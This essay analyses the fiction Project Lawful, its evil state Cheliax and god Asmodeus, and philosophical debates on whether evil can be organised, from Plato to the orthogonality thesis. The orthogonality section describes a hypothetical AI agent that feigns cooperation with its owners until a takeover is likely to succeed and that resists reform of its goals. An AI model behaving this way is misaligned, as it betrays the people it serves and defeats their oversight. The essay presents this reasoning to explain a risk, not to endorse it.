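# Cheliax and Asmodeus in Project Lawful: intelligent evil and the deception of Keltham

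## The story, its world and the ideas needed to follow it

Project Lawful, also called planecrash, is a collaborative fantasy novel about 1.8 million words long. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher known for arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, wrote most of it under the pen name Iarwain with a pseudonymous co-author, lintamande. It takes place in Golarion, a world that the publisher Paizo made for the role-playing game Pathfinder and that lintamande and other writers have since reworked. The antagonists are Asmodeus, the god who rules Hell, and Cheliax, the country that serves him. They routinely practise slavery and torture, and they are disciplined and hard to fool. For much of the book, they work to stop a clever young man from another world from finding out what sort of country he is helping.

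The plot depends heavily on secrets, so readers who want to avoid spoilers may prefer to read the story first. Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash* reproduces the opening instalment's warnings for "a totalitarian state ruled by the literal forces of literal Hell", torture and abuse. Sexual coercion also recurs throughout the plot. Chelish officials expect the women around the hero to sleep with him whether or not they want to, and one official punishes a leading character by having a man rape her.

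### Authors, format and dates

The story is a glowfic, meaning fiction that several authors write in turn as forum posts, each voicing their own characters. Glowfic Wiki's *Glowfic Events and Trends* dates the first one to September 2012 and the word itself to 2014. A glowfic looks like a comment thread whose commenters are fictional. Each post is shown with the character's name, a portrait whose expression shows the character's mood, and the author's name. Some posts have only the portrait and no text. A long run of posts makes a thread, which is roughly like a volume in an ordinary series. Project Lawful is a chain of these threads, beginning with *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*.

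Yudkowsky began publishing stories about dath ilan, the hero's home world, in 2021, and Project Lawful followed within months. On 27 April 2022, in *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences*, Kwa (2022) urged readers to extract the story's lessons on reasoning and publish them as ordinary essays. Kwa estimated that the text published by then would take far more than 100 hours to read. The story passed a million words that year and continued after that.

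Yudkowsky wrote Keltham, the hero, and lintamande wrote Carissa Sevar, the Chelish wizard who becomes his guide. A third writer, apprenticebard, who had helped lintamande adapt Golarion, wrote Korva Tallandria. By the time of Kwa's essay, the newest thread had five authors. As one reader pointed out in reply to Kwa, the two main authors do not always keep to particular characters, and some passages read like a game in progress, in which one author has Keltham try a door and the other decides whether it opens.

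This way of writing makes it risky to treat any speech in the book as its thesis. For example, Keltham argues that if somebody threatens to break your arm unless you hand over your shoes, you should fight, even though a broken arm is worse than lost shoes. Another reader who replied to Kwa first took this for a young man's mistake. The reader thought that people in dath ilan had arranged their society so that refusing threats works out well, and that Keltham was still reasoning as if he lived there. Much further into the book, the same reader concluded that refusing threats was a considered philosophical position and important to the plot. Both readings had some merit, but a reader who stopped early would have been left with a mistaken or incomplete one.

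### The premise and the people

Keltham comes from a world that teaches everyone probability, economics and the theory of cooperation from childhood. He dies in a plane crash and wakes in the world of Golarion, near the Worldwound, a region where demons pour in from another plane and the Chelish army helps to hold them back. There he meets Carissa, who uses a spell to read his thoughts and is startled by how orderly they are. He learns that this world has magic, gods and afterlives but almost no science or industry, and he sees a huge business opportunity. Cheliax gives him a research programme, "the project", staffed with young Chelish wizards. He lectures them on logic and probability, and works out how to use a minor household spell in place of a chemical plant's equipment. He believes he is trading fairly with decent people, but Carissa and her colleagues are extracting everything he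 knows for a state that means to conquer the world. They hide its slavery, torture and policing of thoughts from him.

The reader knows this almost from the start. TV Tropes' *Project Lawful*, a fan-written catalogue of the story's devices, describes much of the book as built on dramatic irony. Keltham sometimes suspects a conspiracy, but he learns the full truth only at the end of the sixth thread. All this happens quickly in the story's own time. A late thread, *the meeting of their minds*, takes place about four months after his arrival.

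The characters who matter most are these:

- Keltham is selfish by the standards of dath ilan but scrupulous about promises, and he hopes to marry two dozen women and father 144 children, to prove that his home world undervalued people like him.
- Carissa Sevar is an army wizard who hopes, when the story opens, to avoid attracting attention, die in due course, go to Hell and be remade there as a devil.
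- Abrogail Thrune II, Queen of Cheliax, is a gifted torturer who despairs of how badly everyone else in the country does it.
- Aspexia Rugatonn, the high priestess, leads the church of Asmodeus and is unusually good at working out what he wants.
- Asmodia, one of the project's researchers, would rather cease to exist than be tortured in Hell for ever, a preference that Carissa finds almost incomprehensible.
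- Ione Sala, another researcher, is willing to sell what she knows to Osirion, the country where Keltham goes after the deception ends.
- Pilar Pineda is sincerely devoted to Asmodeus, so much so that she turns down a place in a pleasant afterlife in order to end up in Hell. Her colleagues mock her for being too unselfish to be properly Evil.
- Korva Tallandria joins the project late and, once Keltham knows the truth, tells him at length what he got wrong. She is a devout Asmodean, and in the background that Glowfic Wiki's *Korva Tallandria (ruin-of-souls)* gives for her, the government executed her older sister.

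### Alignment and where souls go

In Golarion "Evil" is a category with consequences, and people apply it to themselves without embarrassment. Pathfinder sorts people, gods and even countries by alignment, which PathfinderWiki sets out as a grid with two axes. One axis runs from good through neutral to evil, the other from law through neutral to chaos. That makes nine alignments, and each has its own afterlife, as Glowfic Wiki's *Dungeons and Dragons* shows:

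| | Lawful | Neutral | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Heaven | Nirvana | Elysium |
| Neutral | Axis | The Boneyard | The Maelstrom |
| Evil | Hell | Abaddon | The Abyss |

For gods, Law means having tendencies that stay the same over time and that other gods can check. It has little to do with obeying the police. Glowfic Wiki compares a Lawful god to a computer program. The god can show another god its source code, and the other god can verify that no possible input will make the first one lie. A Chaotic god may be honest, but nobody can prove in advance that it will stay honest. Mortals cannot show anyone their source code and hardly know it themselves, so their notions of Law are muddled.

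Lawful beings can be Good or Evil. Asmodeus, who is Evil, and Iomedae, who is Good, are both Lawful gods, and the servants of both keep their agreements, but for different purposes. Asmodeus and his devils always honour the exact words of a contract, but only the exact words, and they let the other party misunderstand and be ruined. Iomedae's paladins must negotiate truthfully, and their code forbids statements that are technically accurate but meant to mislead.

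The other axis, between Good and Evil, is harder to define, and this causes trouble in the story because Keltham goes for months without learning what the local word "Evil" covers. Selfishness is part of it, and Carissa counts as Evil partly because she cares little about people she has no tie to. Yet she cannot bear the thought of any soul being destroyed, even a stranger's, and she hates Abaddon because souls get eaten there. Keltham imagines a world of people like himself who would keep their word even if nobody would ever find out that they had broken it, and he concedes that Golarion would not call them Good.

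After death, each person stands trial for how they lived, unless they have sold their soul. A servant of Pharasma, the goddess of the dead, presides. Afterlives may send advocates to claim the soul, and Nirvana sends one to every trial to argue that even very evil people deserve paradise. In the Good afterlives, nobody alters a person's character without informed consent. In Hell, devils torture the dead and, after some centuries, turn a few of them into new devils, removing their free will.

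A government that serves Hell therefore gains when its citizens do wrong, because wrongdoing decides where they go when they die. No real government has had that motive. Death is also a weaker threat than on Earth, because any state or church that can afford a powerful priest and the materials can have people brought back to life, and a believer like Pilar is looking forward to Hell anyway.

### What the gods can tell their followers

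Asmodeus, like the other gods of Golarion, is far more intelligent than any mortal, but for the most part he can't tell Cheliax what to do about Keltham. Treaties among the gods limit how far each may intervene in the world of the living. Intervening also uses up power that a god could have used elsewhere. According to Glowfic Wiki, if a god sends a miracle to save a hundred thousand people, something only slightly less valuable probably goes undone.

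Well-educated believers are therefore reluctant to ask for help. In Lastwall, a country closely tied to Iomedae, officials hold an inquiry every time she sends them a vision, into whether they could have managed without it. Her priests limit the questions they use magic to ask her, cutting duplicates and choosing the ones whose answers will be most informative.

Gods also struggle to make themselves understood, because many of their concerns do not translate into human terms. Abadar, the god of trade and fair exchange, is so alien that he has done a fairly poor job of explaining what he stands for. In one scene quoted on TV Tropes, Irori, a god who began as a mortal monk, tries to tell Carissa that he is proud of her and that she never needed his help. According to the narration, the message will come across badly because it runs against what he is the god of, but he is trying very hard anyway.

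The gods can also no longer use prophecy to steer mortals indirectly. A group of Chaotic Good gods murdered the god Aroden because they had realised that his death would break prophecy. Keltham puzzles nearly all the gods, and Nethys, a god who sees everything and went mad, may be the only one who understands what Keltham is.

So the churches get fragments, which mortals have to apply to circumstances that keep changing after the message was sent. Rugatonn has spent her career doing this, and she is often annoyed with people who do it badly. Humans carry out most of the deception, and they have to guess what a mind much greater than their own would want.

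### Coherence, and two kinds of value

Judging whether Cheliax and its god make sense as villains requires a standard for making sense. The story's standard, which Yudkowsky also uses outside it, is coherence, which means having beliefs and aims that fit together, so that an agent does not defeat its own purposes. Someone who runs the heating and the air conditioning in the same room at the same time is incoherent, because they are paying to work against whatever temperature they want.

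Beliefs can clash in the same way. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance that it will stay dry. He should be happy to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. He has spent £1.20 and exactly one ticket will pay out, so he loses 20p whatever the weather. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and a family of theorems shows that only someone whose probabilities obey the usual rules is safe from it. Wanting two things that compete is not a failure of this kind. A parent who wants both to finish work and to see the children can still decide each evening which matters more.

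*the meeting of their minds* applies the idea to a harder case. By this point Keltham has learned what Hell is and is preparing to destroy all of creation if he cannot end Hell any other way. The prospect is agony to him, and since he expects to go ahead regardless, he could use magic and training to make himself mind less. The narration gives a reason not to. Minding less would make him readier to destroy the world, and there is some small chance that the world is not as it appears and he ought to stop. If that chance is one in a thousand and a trillion lives are at stake, the change would lose a billion lives on average, judged by his present values. In every other case he would act just as he would have done anyway, so a coherent agent gains nothing to offset the loss. By this reasoning, such an agent almost never alters its own aims and never has cause to be at war with itself. But Keltham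 was nothing like this when he made the choice, according to the same passage. He was in pain, divided, and tempted by a relief that a better-ordered mind would not have needed.

Nothing in that argument depends on the aims being good. It would protect a torturer's goals from revision just as well as a rescuer's.

The remaining distinction is between final and instrumental value. A thing has final value for someone who wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value for someone who wants it as a means to something else. When a woman buys a bus ticket to visit her sister, the visit has final value for her and the ticket has instrumental value. If her sister moved in next door, she would stop buying tickets and wouldn't miss them. Running has both kinds of value for a man who took it up for his health and now also enjoys it for its own sake.

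Asmodeus might want pain as a means to obedient and useful servants, or he might want it for its own sake. If it is a means, torture that leaves servants less useful is a mistake, and a competent Hell would stop. If he wants pain for its own sake, he may accept worse servants to get it without being inconsistent. An observer couldn't tell from a single flogging why he wants pain. Lawful Evil characters tend to describe themselves as pragmatists who hurt people for results. Carissa has planned her whole afterlife around that description, and she comes to wonder whether it is true.

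## Can evil be organised? Answers from Plato to the orthogonality thesis

In seeing herself as a pragmatist, Carissa assumes that cruelty and good organisation can go together. Philosophers have argued about this for more than two thousand years. Some have thought that wickedness spoils any group or mind it enters, while others have seen no reason why it should make anyone worse at planning. Their arguments help in judging Cheliax, whether or not Project Lawful was written with them in mind. Only the most recent, the orthogonality thesis, has an obvious connection with the story, because Yudkowsky has also written about it outside the fiction.

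### Plato and the gang of thieves

In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, argues for evil. He has little interest in pickpockets, though he grants that picking pockets is profitable if undetected. He admires people who can bring whole cities under their control, and calls them intelligent and good. He regards justice as a kind of noble simplicity.

Socrates answers with a question about teamwork, and the argument goes like this:

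1. A city, an army or a gang of thieves can't accomplish anything together if its members wrong one another.
2. This is because injustice produces hatred and factions, while justice produces agreement.
3. Injustice has the same effect at every scale. It sets large groups against themselves, it makes enemies of two partners, and it leaves a single person too divided to act.
4. Completely unjust people would therefore be incapable of doing anything together.
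5. So when wicked people do pull something off, there must have been some justice among them. They were only half corrupted.

Suppose four burglars agree to split the takings equally. The driver won't wait outside if he expects the other three to leave by the back door with the bag. If he does wait, he trusts them to keep a promise, and keeping promises is part of what Socrates means by justice. Paul Shorey explains in a note to his translation (*Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930) that an unjust city is strong in spite of its injustice, because of whatever justice it has left.

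The obvious reply is that the burglars can be fair to each other and still rob everyone else. Shorey's notes include several versions of it. John Locke thought that outlaws keep faith among themselves as "rules of convenience", which doesn't show whether they care about justice. Leslie Stephen, a Victorian critic, called a thief's loyalty to his gang a "spurious or class morality". His contemporary Herbert Spencer agreed with Plato that a society can't attack outsiders successfully while its members are attacking each other. But that is practical advice for conquerors, and a gang that followed it would become more dangerous.

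Thrasymachus could have said this himself, since his own example was a city that enslaves other cities. But by this stage he has stopped arguing and says he agrees only to please Socrates. The argument refutes him on complete injustice but not on injustice towards outsiders, which was most of what he wanted to defend.

Plato's argument is weaker for single people than for groups. Two thieves can cheat each other, but Shorey notes that Aristotle asked whether a man can wrong himself at all, and that the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus thought the expression absurd. Plato's reply is that one person can have competing desires. But competing duties can divide a person too, and a villain who wants only one thing isn't divided. For the argument to work, Plato would need to show that bad desires conflict with each other more than good ones do.

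### Kant's devils

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wrote that he believed a republic was the only form of government that fully respected human rights. He knew the common objection that only angels could run one, and replied that even a race of devils could organise a state, "as long as they can think".

Kant's devils all want laws, because laws keep them alive, but each secretly wants to be exempt. The task is to design a constitution under which these private intentions check one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they didn't have them. Kant doesn't supply the constitution, but part of it could deal with taxes. Suppose a thousand devils want an army to protect them, and each wants the other 999 to pay for it. They agree that a tax collector may keep a tenth of any unpaid tax he uncovers, and that an auditor will earn a similar reward for catching a crooked collector.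 The army gets its money, and the devils become, in Kant's terms, good citizens without becoming good people.

This works only if the devils are selfish rather than malicious. A devil who would burn down his own house to see the fire spread next door won't be deterred by a fine. The devils must also care about their own survival and be able to see that the law protects it. And none of them can be powerful enough to exempt himself from the law, as they all want to do, because Kant's method relies on setting each power against another of similar strength, and an absolute ruler has no equal.

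Kant accordingly had a low opinion of despotism. He thought that laws weaken as an empire grows, and that a "soulless despotism" eventually collapses into anarchy. Until then, it keeps the peace by draining everyone's energy. He used the nation of devils to argue that bad motives are compatible with good institutions, so the example doesn't show that a tyranny can run well. He also expected good institutions to improve people's morals over time, so devils who followed his advice might become less evil.

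### Hart and Fuller on wicked law

In April 1957 the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a lecture at Harvard Law School defending the legal positivist view that there is no necessary connection between law and morality, according to N.Y.U. Law Review's *Fifty Years Later* (2008). The published version, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), drew a long reply from the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller. Both men argued largely about a real case, Nazi Germany.

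One of their examples was a woman who wanted to be rid of her husband. In 1944 he made insulting remarks about Hitler while home on leave from the army, and she reported him. A military court sentenced him to death, though the authorities eventually sent him back to the front instead. In 1949 a West German court tried the wife for unlawfully depriving him of his freedom. She argued that he had broken the law at the time. The court convicted her anyway, ruling that the statute offended every decent person's sense of justice.

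Hart thought the court had blurred the issue, and preferred to say plainly that "laws may be law but too evil to be obeyed". He argued that if the country wanted to punish the wife, it should pass an openly retroactive law and admit that it was sacrificing one principle to save another. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, answered that Hart had not looked closely enough at the Nazi statutes. The one that carried the death penalty dealt with public incitement, and the husband had been talking to his wife at home. The Nazi courts had generally ignored that limit. A second statute did cover some private remarks, but it allowed only imprisonment. Fuller thought the postwar German judges were being asked to respect a legal system that had not followed its own laws.

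This is partly a dispute about labels. Fuller also preferred a retroactive statute in the end, for somewhat different reasons. According to *Dworkin and Unjust Law* (Dyzenhaus, 2022), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later concluded that the puzzle of evil law is close to a verbal dispute, because everyone agrees that judges shouldn't enforce such laws. But Hart and Fuller also disagreed about whether a system with evil aims can be as intelligent and consistent as one with good aims, which no choice of words can settle.

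Hart thought that evil could be organised. A poisoner whose victim recovers may say "I ought to have given her a second dose", where "ought" means that the dose would have served the purpose, not that it would have been moral. Hart then imagined a judge in a tyranny sentencing a critic of the regime. The judge looks for a sentence that will terrify the public but leave the prisoner's family some hope, because people who have both hope and fear are easier to control. By the regime's standards, this thoughtful decision is better than mechanically applying a table of penalties. Hart added that officials administering a vile code could grasp its "spirit" and apply it sensibly to unforeseen cases.

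Fuller rejected this. He believed that "coherence and goodness have more affinity than coherence and evil", though he admitted this might seem naive. He argued that having to explain and justify their decisions generally pulls people towards better ones. He found it hard to imagine judges gradually making the law more perfectly wicked, case by case. He also pointed out that even very bad regimes tend to be reluctant to write their cruelties into law.

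Fuller also had an argument that doesn't depend on anybody's conscience. It concerns an absolute monarch who cares only about himself. He promises rewards for obedience and threatens punishment for disobedience, but he is forgetful and never checks who did what, so he regularly punishes the loyal and rewards the disobedient. He won't get what he wants until his actions match his words. If he fixes that but starts giving orders too vague for anyone to follow, he is no better off. Fuller's name for the discipline this king lacks is the "internal morality of law".

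The story of the king supports less than Fuller hoped. The king needs to be consistent and clear, but a selfish man can learn to be both and stay selfish. Hart could accept the whole story and say that the king has become a more competent tyrant.

Fuller's evidence from Germany is harder to dismiss. In the summer of 1934 Hitler had more than seventy members of his own party killed, and afterwards he had his cabinet pass a law approving "the measures taken". There were rumours of secret laws, and when legal procedure was inconvenient the party could act in the streets. Fuller observed that the damage was worst in the branches of law with the most repellent aims, while ordinary private law showed nothing comparable. He thought this was more than a coincidence. But it might only reflect the regime's political reasons to cheat, which were strong in trials of its critics and weak in a dispute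 over a delivery of coal. One regime isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Fuller later listed eight requirements of law. Laws must be general, public, forward-looking, intelligible, consistent, possible to obey and stable, and officials must apply them as written. *Is it possible to be Lawful Evil?* (2025), a post on the role-playing games blog Monsters and Manuals, goes through these requirements and applies the dispute to Asmodeus's alignment. Critics have long objected that a government could meet all eight and still be monstrous. For example, a law that sends every red-haired person to the mines at eighteen could meet them. Fuller's position is a prediction that rulers who wanted such things would probably not accept so many restraints on themselves.

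Hart, for his part, conceded that a legal system must protect at least some people from violence and theft. Human beings are easy to injure and need food, so without this protection there would be little point in having other rules. If we had shells like giant land crabs and could draw our food from the air, even this would be unnecessary. But the protected group can be small. A slave-owning state might treat the owners with scrupulous fairness under a written legal code and give their slaves no protection, much like Plato's gang, whose members are honest with one another.

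### The orthogonality thesis

All these arguments assume agents that are human, or close to it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, asked what could be true of minds in general, because he was worried about what a very intelligent machine might want. He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He repeated the thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

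Bostrom's thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. Some philosophers use "rational" for something richer. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that such a man could be an excellent planner. He also allows that there may be moral facts which would motivate anyone who fully understood them. A mind might lack that understanding and still be extremely capable.

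The orthogonality thesis has a few limits. A very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent creature with an urgent wish to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also warns that the thesis is about what is logically possible. Engineers could still find it very hard to give a machine the goal they intended.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates two claims that people often treat as one. The weak form of the thesis is that a mind that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible can exist, because a mind can work out how to make paperclips. The strong form adds that this mind need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, and that reasoning well about paperclips would be no harder for it than the problem itself requires. People sometimes state the strong form as the claim that such minds are no harder to make. This is accurate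 if it means no harder to design, but a particular training method may still be more likely to produce some goals than others.

To make the strong form plausible, Yudkowsky supposes that aliens offer us a million dollars for each paperclip. We would have no special trouble earning the money by studying metals and building factories, and we would remember to eat. He then imagines an agent that does the same things without the aliens' offer, because it wants the paperclips. If the paid human could outthink this agent, perhaps because the agent needed a blind spot to avoid noticing that its life was pointless, the strong form would be false, though the weak form could still be true.

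Suppose such an agent runs a factory for human owners and expects to make 100 million paperclips over its working life if it cooperates. It could instead try to seize all the steel in the region, which would yield a billion paperclips if it succeeded and none if it failed. At a 5% chance of success, the attempt would yield 50 million paperclips on average, so the agent stays at its post and is pleasant to everyone. At 20%, the average rises to 200 million, and the agent turns on its owners. It switches once the chance passes 10%, though its goal hasn't changed and it never felt any hostility. Bostrom makes the same point with a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which would behave well only as long as doing so produced more digits.

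The agent would also resist attempts to reform it, for the same reason that a coherent Keltham would not have changed his own aims. Yudkowsky compares such an agent to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

One could respond by defining intelligence to include having reasonable aims. Yudkowsky replies that if something can build machinery around a star to capture its energy, refusing to call it intelligent won't make it any less powerful. This resembles the argument over whether Nazi statutes deserved the name of law, where the choice of word also doesn't settle how well the statutes worked.

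If the thesis is right, Fuller's belief about coherence and goodness can't be true of every possible mind, though it may well be true of people. The thesis also doesn't show how common capable villains are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises the habit of going from "such minds are possible" to "intelligence and motives have almost nothing to do with each other".

### Where an evil state should succeed and where it should break

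A state like Cheliax should do well at conquest. Plato's argument allows this as long as the soldiers deal fairly with each other, and Hart and Bostrom see no obstacle. Such a state should also be able to run honest markets. Kant's devils would want enforceable contracts, and Fuller found that ordinary private law held up comparatively well even under Hitler.

Trouble should start when the state is cruel to people whose help it needs. If Plato is right, officials who expect their colleagues to torture them will form factions, hide their mistakes and become unable to act together. Kant would expect fear to keep them obedient as long as obeying is safer for each of them, but that calculation changes if believers may look forward to dying. Hart's minimum requires a class of insiders with real protection, so the system is in danger if even its high officials have none. Fuller would look for the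 first signs of decay in the political trials and torture chambers, where the urge to hurt someone can easily lead officials to punish people regardless of what they did.

Kant and Fuller would both expect further problems with an absolute ruler, since nobody can force him to be consistent. Asmodeus has some of the self-restraint that Fuller's king lacked, because he always keeps to the exact words of his contracts. But his instructions reach his followers in fragments, and unclear instructions also ruined the king's plans.

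The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect Asmodeus himself to break down. If he wants pain for its own sake, he can pursue it as intelligently as Abadar pursues trade. But the thesis is about single minds, and Asmodeus has to govern through human beings whose goals he did not choose, most of whom would prefer not to be tortured. His country could therefore be badly run even if he is perfectly coherent. If Fuller is right about people, the cruellest offices in Cheliax should also make the most mistakes.

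## How Asmodeus and Cheliax were made, and how they rule

Asmodeus and Cheliax both come from role-playing games, where a villain has to be worth fighting and few players care whether his country could feed itself. Game designers had been adding to both for decades before the glowfic Project Lawful adopted them and explored how such a country would work.

### From Dungeons & Dragons to Paizo

In the original Dungeons & Dragons (1974), players chose between lawful, neutral and chaotic, so there was no Lawful Evil. An early rulebook treated chaotic behaviour as usually the same as evil. In 1976 Gary Gygax, the game's co-creator, published an article that added a second axis, from good to evil, so a character could be both orderly and wicked, like a tyrant. Later rulebooks describe Lawful Evil characters as people who need a well-ordered system to get what they want.

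Asmodeus first appeared in the *Monster Manual* of 1977, which took his name from a demon in the Book of Tobit. He ruled the Nine Hells, where devils take new forms as they rise through a strict hierarchy. The publisher left him out of the early second-edition books because it worried about religious protesters, and did not name him again until 1999.

Asmodeus has several incompatible life stories in the game. One of them, in *Fiendish Codex II* (2006), could almost be a plan for Cheliax. In it, the gods can't understand why mortals ignore their instructions. Asmodeus, who still works for them, explains that they have been relying on voluntary compliance, and he invents punishment. They sign a contract that lets him punish wicked souls in a realm of his own and draw magical power from them. Eventually the gods notice that fewer souls are reaching the heavens because he has been tempting people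 into damnation, and when they complain, he tells them to read the fine print.

The mythical Asmodeus is in the public domain, so other publishers could use him. Paizo made him a god in Golarion and gave him a country, Cheliax, which it covered in two sourcebooks, *Cheliax, Empire of Devils* (2009) and *Cheliax, The Infernal Empire* (2015).

Paizo never quite settled how well Cheliax works. The introduction to the Cheliax player faction, in PathfinderWiki's *Cheliax (faction)*, calls the empire "a perfect machine of hellfire and blood". Paizo's *Old Cheliax* (2019) describes a country that looks from outside like a failing state, run by nobles who care more about their own power than their people.

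The details in PathfinderWiki's *Cheliax* mostly fit the second description. The laws try to regulate nearly every part of life, but officials don't enforce many of them until they want to get rid of somebody. Queen Abrogail II often changes her mind and has her old edicts erased. The government issues a new official history every three months and burns the last one, and the gaps sometimes make the new version unreadable. Fuller would easily have recognized the faults in this system, since the laws are unstable and officials don't apply them as written.

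### How Hell got a country

In the setting's invented history, Cheliax was an empire whose patron was Aroden, a god who had once been mortal. Because of a prophecy, people expected him to return in the year 4606 of Golarion's calendar and lead humanity into a new age, with Cheliax as the leading nation. He died instead. The king had based his authority on the prophecy, so he lost control of the noble families, who fought each other for more than thirty years.

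House Thrune won the war. According to PathfinderWiki's *House Thrune*, the family had followed diabolism, the worship of devils, long before Aroden's death. Late in the war Abrogail Thrune, the present queen's great-grandmother, signed a pact that placed her and her family under Hell's control in return for devils as soldiers and advisers. She became queen in 4640 and made the worship of Asmodeus the state religion. Her subjects didn't much like living under devil-worshippers, but they preferred it to more war. Cheliax still has an annual holiday, Loyalty Day, to celebrate the treaty that began her rule, according to PathfinderWiki's *Thrune Ascendancy*.

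The ruling family has often lacked the loyalty that the holiday is meant to encourage. Abrogail I's son murdered her after 32 years, then died two years later from eating badly prepared fish. His cousin took over and disappeared. The next queen drowned, and her heir chose not to investigate. That heir then fell through the ice on a river. Plato would have expected such disloyalty among the rulers of an unjust city, but the state survived the loss of all five, and Abrogail II has so far survived as well.

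### What the glowfic authors changed

The glowfic authors kept the outline of this history. Glowfic Wiki's *Context Summary*, which introduces a separate chain of stories with the same early history, dates Aroden's death to about a hundred years ago and the start of Asmodean rule to about seventy years ago. The glowfic authors' main complaint, in Glowfic Wiki's *Golarion*, was that Paizo's countries hardly affect each other. A revolution in one country has few consequences next door, and countries don't form shifting alliances as real states do. Once neighbours behave like real governments, Cheliax needs a reason to exist and a way to survive.

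Asmodeus acquired Cheliax largely because of Rovagug, a monstrous being locked inside the planet who would eat the universe if it got out. A treaty obliges the major gods to watch for escape attempts. They used to do this through prophecy, but prophecy stopped working when Aroden died, and the alternatives take far more resources. A god who controls a country can order its people to do some of the watching. Abadar, the god of trade, acquired Osirion largely for the same reason, which few mortals know.

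Cheliax survives partly because its enemies need it. Its army and allied orders of knights hold the forts along the northern edge of the Worldwound and supply them by teleportation. No other country could afford this, and Cheliax can afford it only because Hell pays. Anyone planning to invade would have to consider who would hold those forts afterwards. Most of the powers with forces there have signed a treaty not to interfere with each other's operations. The treaty protects Chelish deserters who stay on as independent adventurers, so Chelish commanders have to worry about desertion.

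Project Lawful also removes spells, or makes them rare or weaker, where ordinary use would have transformed the economy. Otherwise, readers might reasonably ask why Golarion was still poor, and Keltham would have much less to sell.

Project Lawful does not make Cheliax good at everything. In its version, Galt and Andoran broke away fairly recently, and the rich, well-equipped Chelish army performed badly against them. Morale was poor, officers had risen through political skill and knew little about commanding troops, and units cut off from headquarters couldn't take initiative. Hell has since sent a senior devil, Gorthoklek, to turn the army into a serious force. Project Lawful includes this failure deliberately, and it is much the kind that the philosophers' arguments predict.

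### What Asmodeus wants

Asmodeus is the god of pride, tyranny, compacts and slavery. These words are only approximate, as human words for a god's concerns usually are, but he seems to want at least tyranny and slavery for their own sake. The Chelish hierarchy deliberately encourages arbitrary despotism as a religious duty, though its more intelligent members know they have to stop when it would reduce competence too much. If tyranny were only a management technique, they would use it only where it worked and wouldn't need to limit it this way.

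Asmodeus's honesty about contracts is easier to explain as a means to an end. He needs others to sign, and other gods would refuse if they checked his nature and found that he might cheat. In the legends that Keltham reads in a library in Osirion, Asmodeus fought beside Abadar and several Good gods to imprison Rovagug, and Abadar made a key to the prison that only Asmodeus can turn. It would be odd to make such a key for someone who broke promises. But Asmodeus is also a god of compacts, so he may value them for their own sake too.

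Asmodeus offers reliability without fairness. This is enough for a party with good lawyers, but it helps a farmer very little. If a farmer sells his soul for ten years of good harvests, for example, a devil can keep the contract by delivering all ten, yet make grain almost worthless by giving the same weather to the whole province. Abadar's priests would find this contemptible, because they try to divide the gains from a trade evenly, as far as both sides can estimate them.

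Asmodeus will also trade away things he wants. According to a Glowfic Wiki note on the first thread, he agreed to reduce the number of souls sent to Hell in a bargain with Milani, the Chaotic Good god who led the plot to kill Aroden. He presumably got something he valued more, whereas a god driven by hatred might have refused to deal with her.

According to TV Tropes, Asmodeus strongly disapproves of mortals having acquired free will. He may dislike it because it makes people unreliable servants, or he may object to free will in itself. Either motive would explain why Hell removes it from the few tortured souls it turns into devils, which gives Asmodeus a kind of servant he can't get among the living.

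Carissa finds this attractive. When she first reads Keltham's mind, its orderliness seems to her like what a person might have with less free will, and she grows more impatient to get to Hell and lose her own. She is mistaken, because Keltham learned to think this way from teachers in dath ilan, who didn't have to take away any of his free will.

### How the state works

Cheliax teaches its state religion to children in school. During a war among the gods, Keltham asks Carissa how to pray, and she gives him a lesson she learned there. He should imagine that his god is drawing a better world in grains of sand, and that he is one of the grains. He should be light enough to reach the place where he is needed, and tenacious enough that no wind can move him from it. Keltham is touched, but Carissa has changed the lesson slightly for him. Nobody ever told her that Asmodeus was trying to make the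 world better. The rest of the lesson describes quite accurately what Asmodeus wants from a subject.

Temple schools have used harsher methods. When instructors noticed a child who seemed fond of other children, they forced that child to do Evil deeds until the fondness went away. This served Asmodeus by moving the child closer to damnation and removing a loyalty that could compete with obedience. During the first thread, Hell orders the temples to stop as part of the bargain with Milani, but adults have already absorbed the lesson. The Chelish dialect has a word for "friend" that nobody uses, and Asmodia, one of the project's researchers, can't work out why she is so happy to have Korva around.

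Officials use magic to read minds and punish heresy. This gives a mortal government a crude version of the gods' power to check each other's honesty. It helps Asmodeus by exposing disloyalty before anyone acts on it. It also makes conspiracies very hard to start, since people who can't safely think about treason are unlikely to discuss it.

It is less effective at producing belief. People who would suffer for doubting learn not to notice their doubts, and some build their whole identity on not noticing. Keltham's lectures are largely about how to catch yourself doing this. That skill is dangerous for a Chelish student. If she realizes that she never believed in Asmodeanism, she can no longer pretend to herself that she did, and the next person to read her mind will find out too.

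Torture is routine in Cheliax. The terror and submission it produces please Asmodeus whether or not anyone works harder afterwards, though Abrogail thinks almost everyone there does it badly. Killing people is less useful, since many Asmodeans look forward to Hell. Abrogail instead turns people to stone and stores the statues where they will be hard to retrieve, so that they neither live nor reach Hell. This also keeps anything embarrassing they know about her from becoming gossip among devils.

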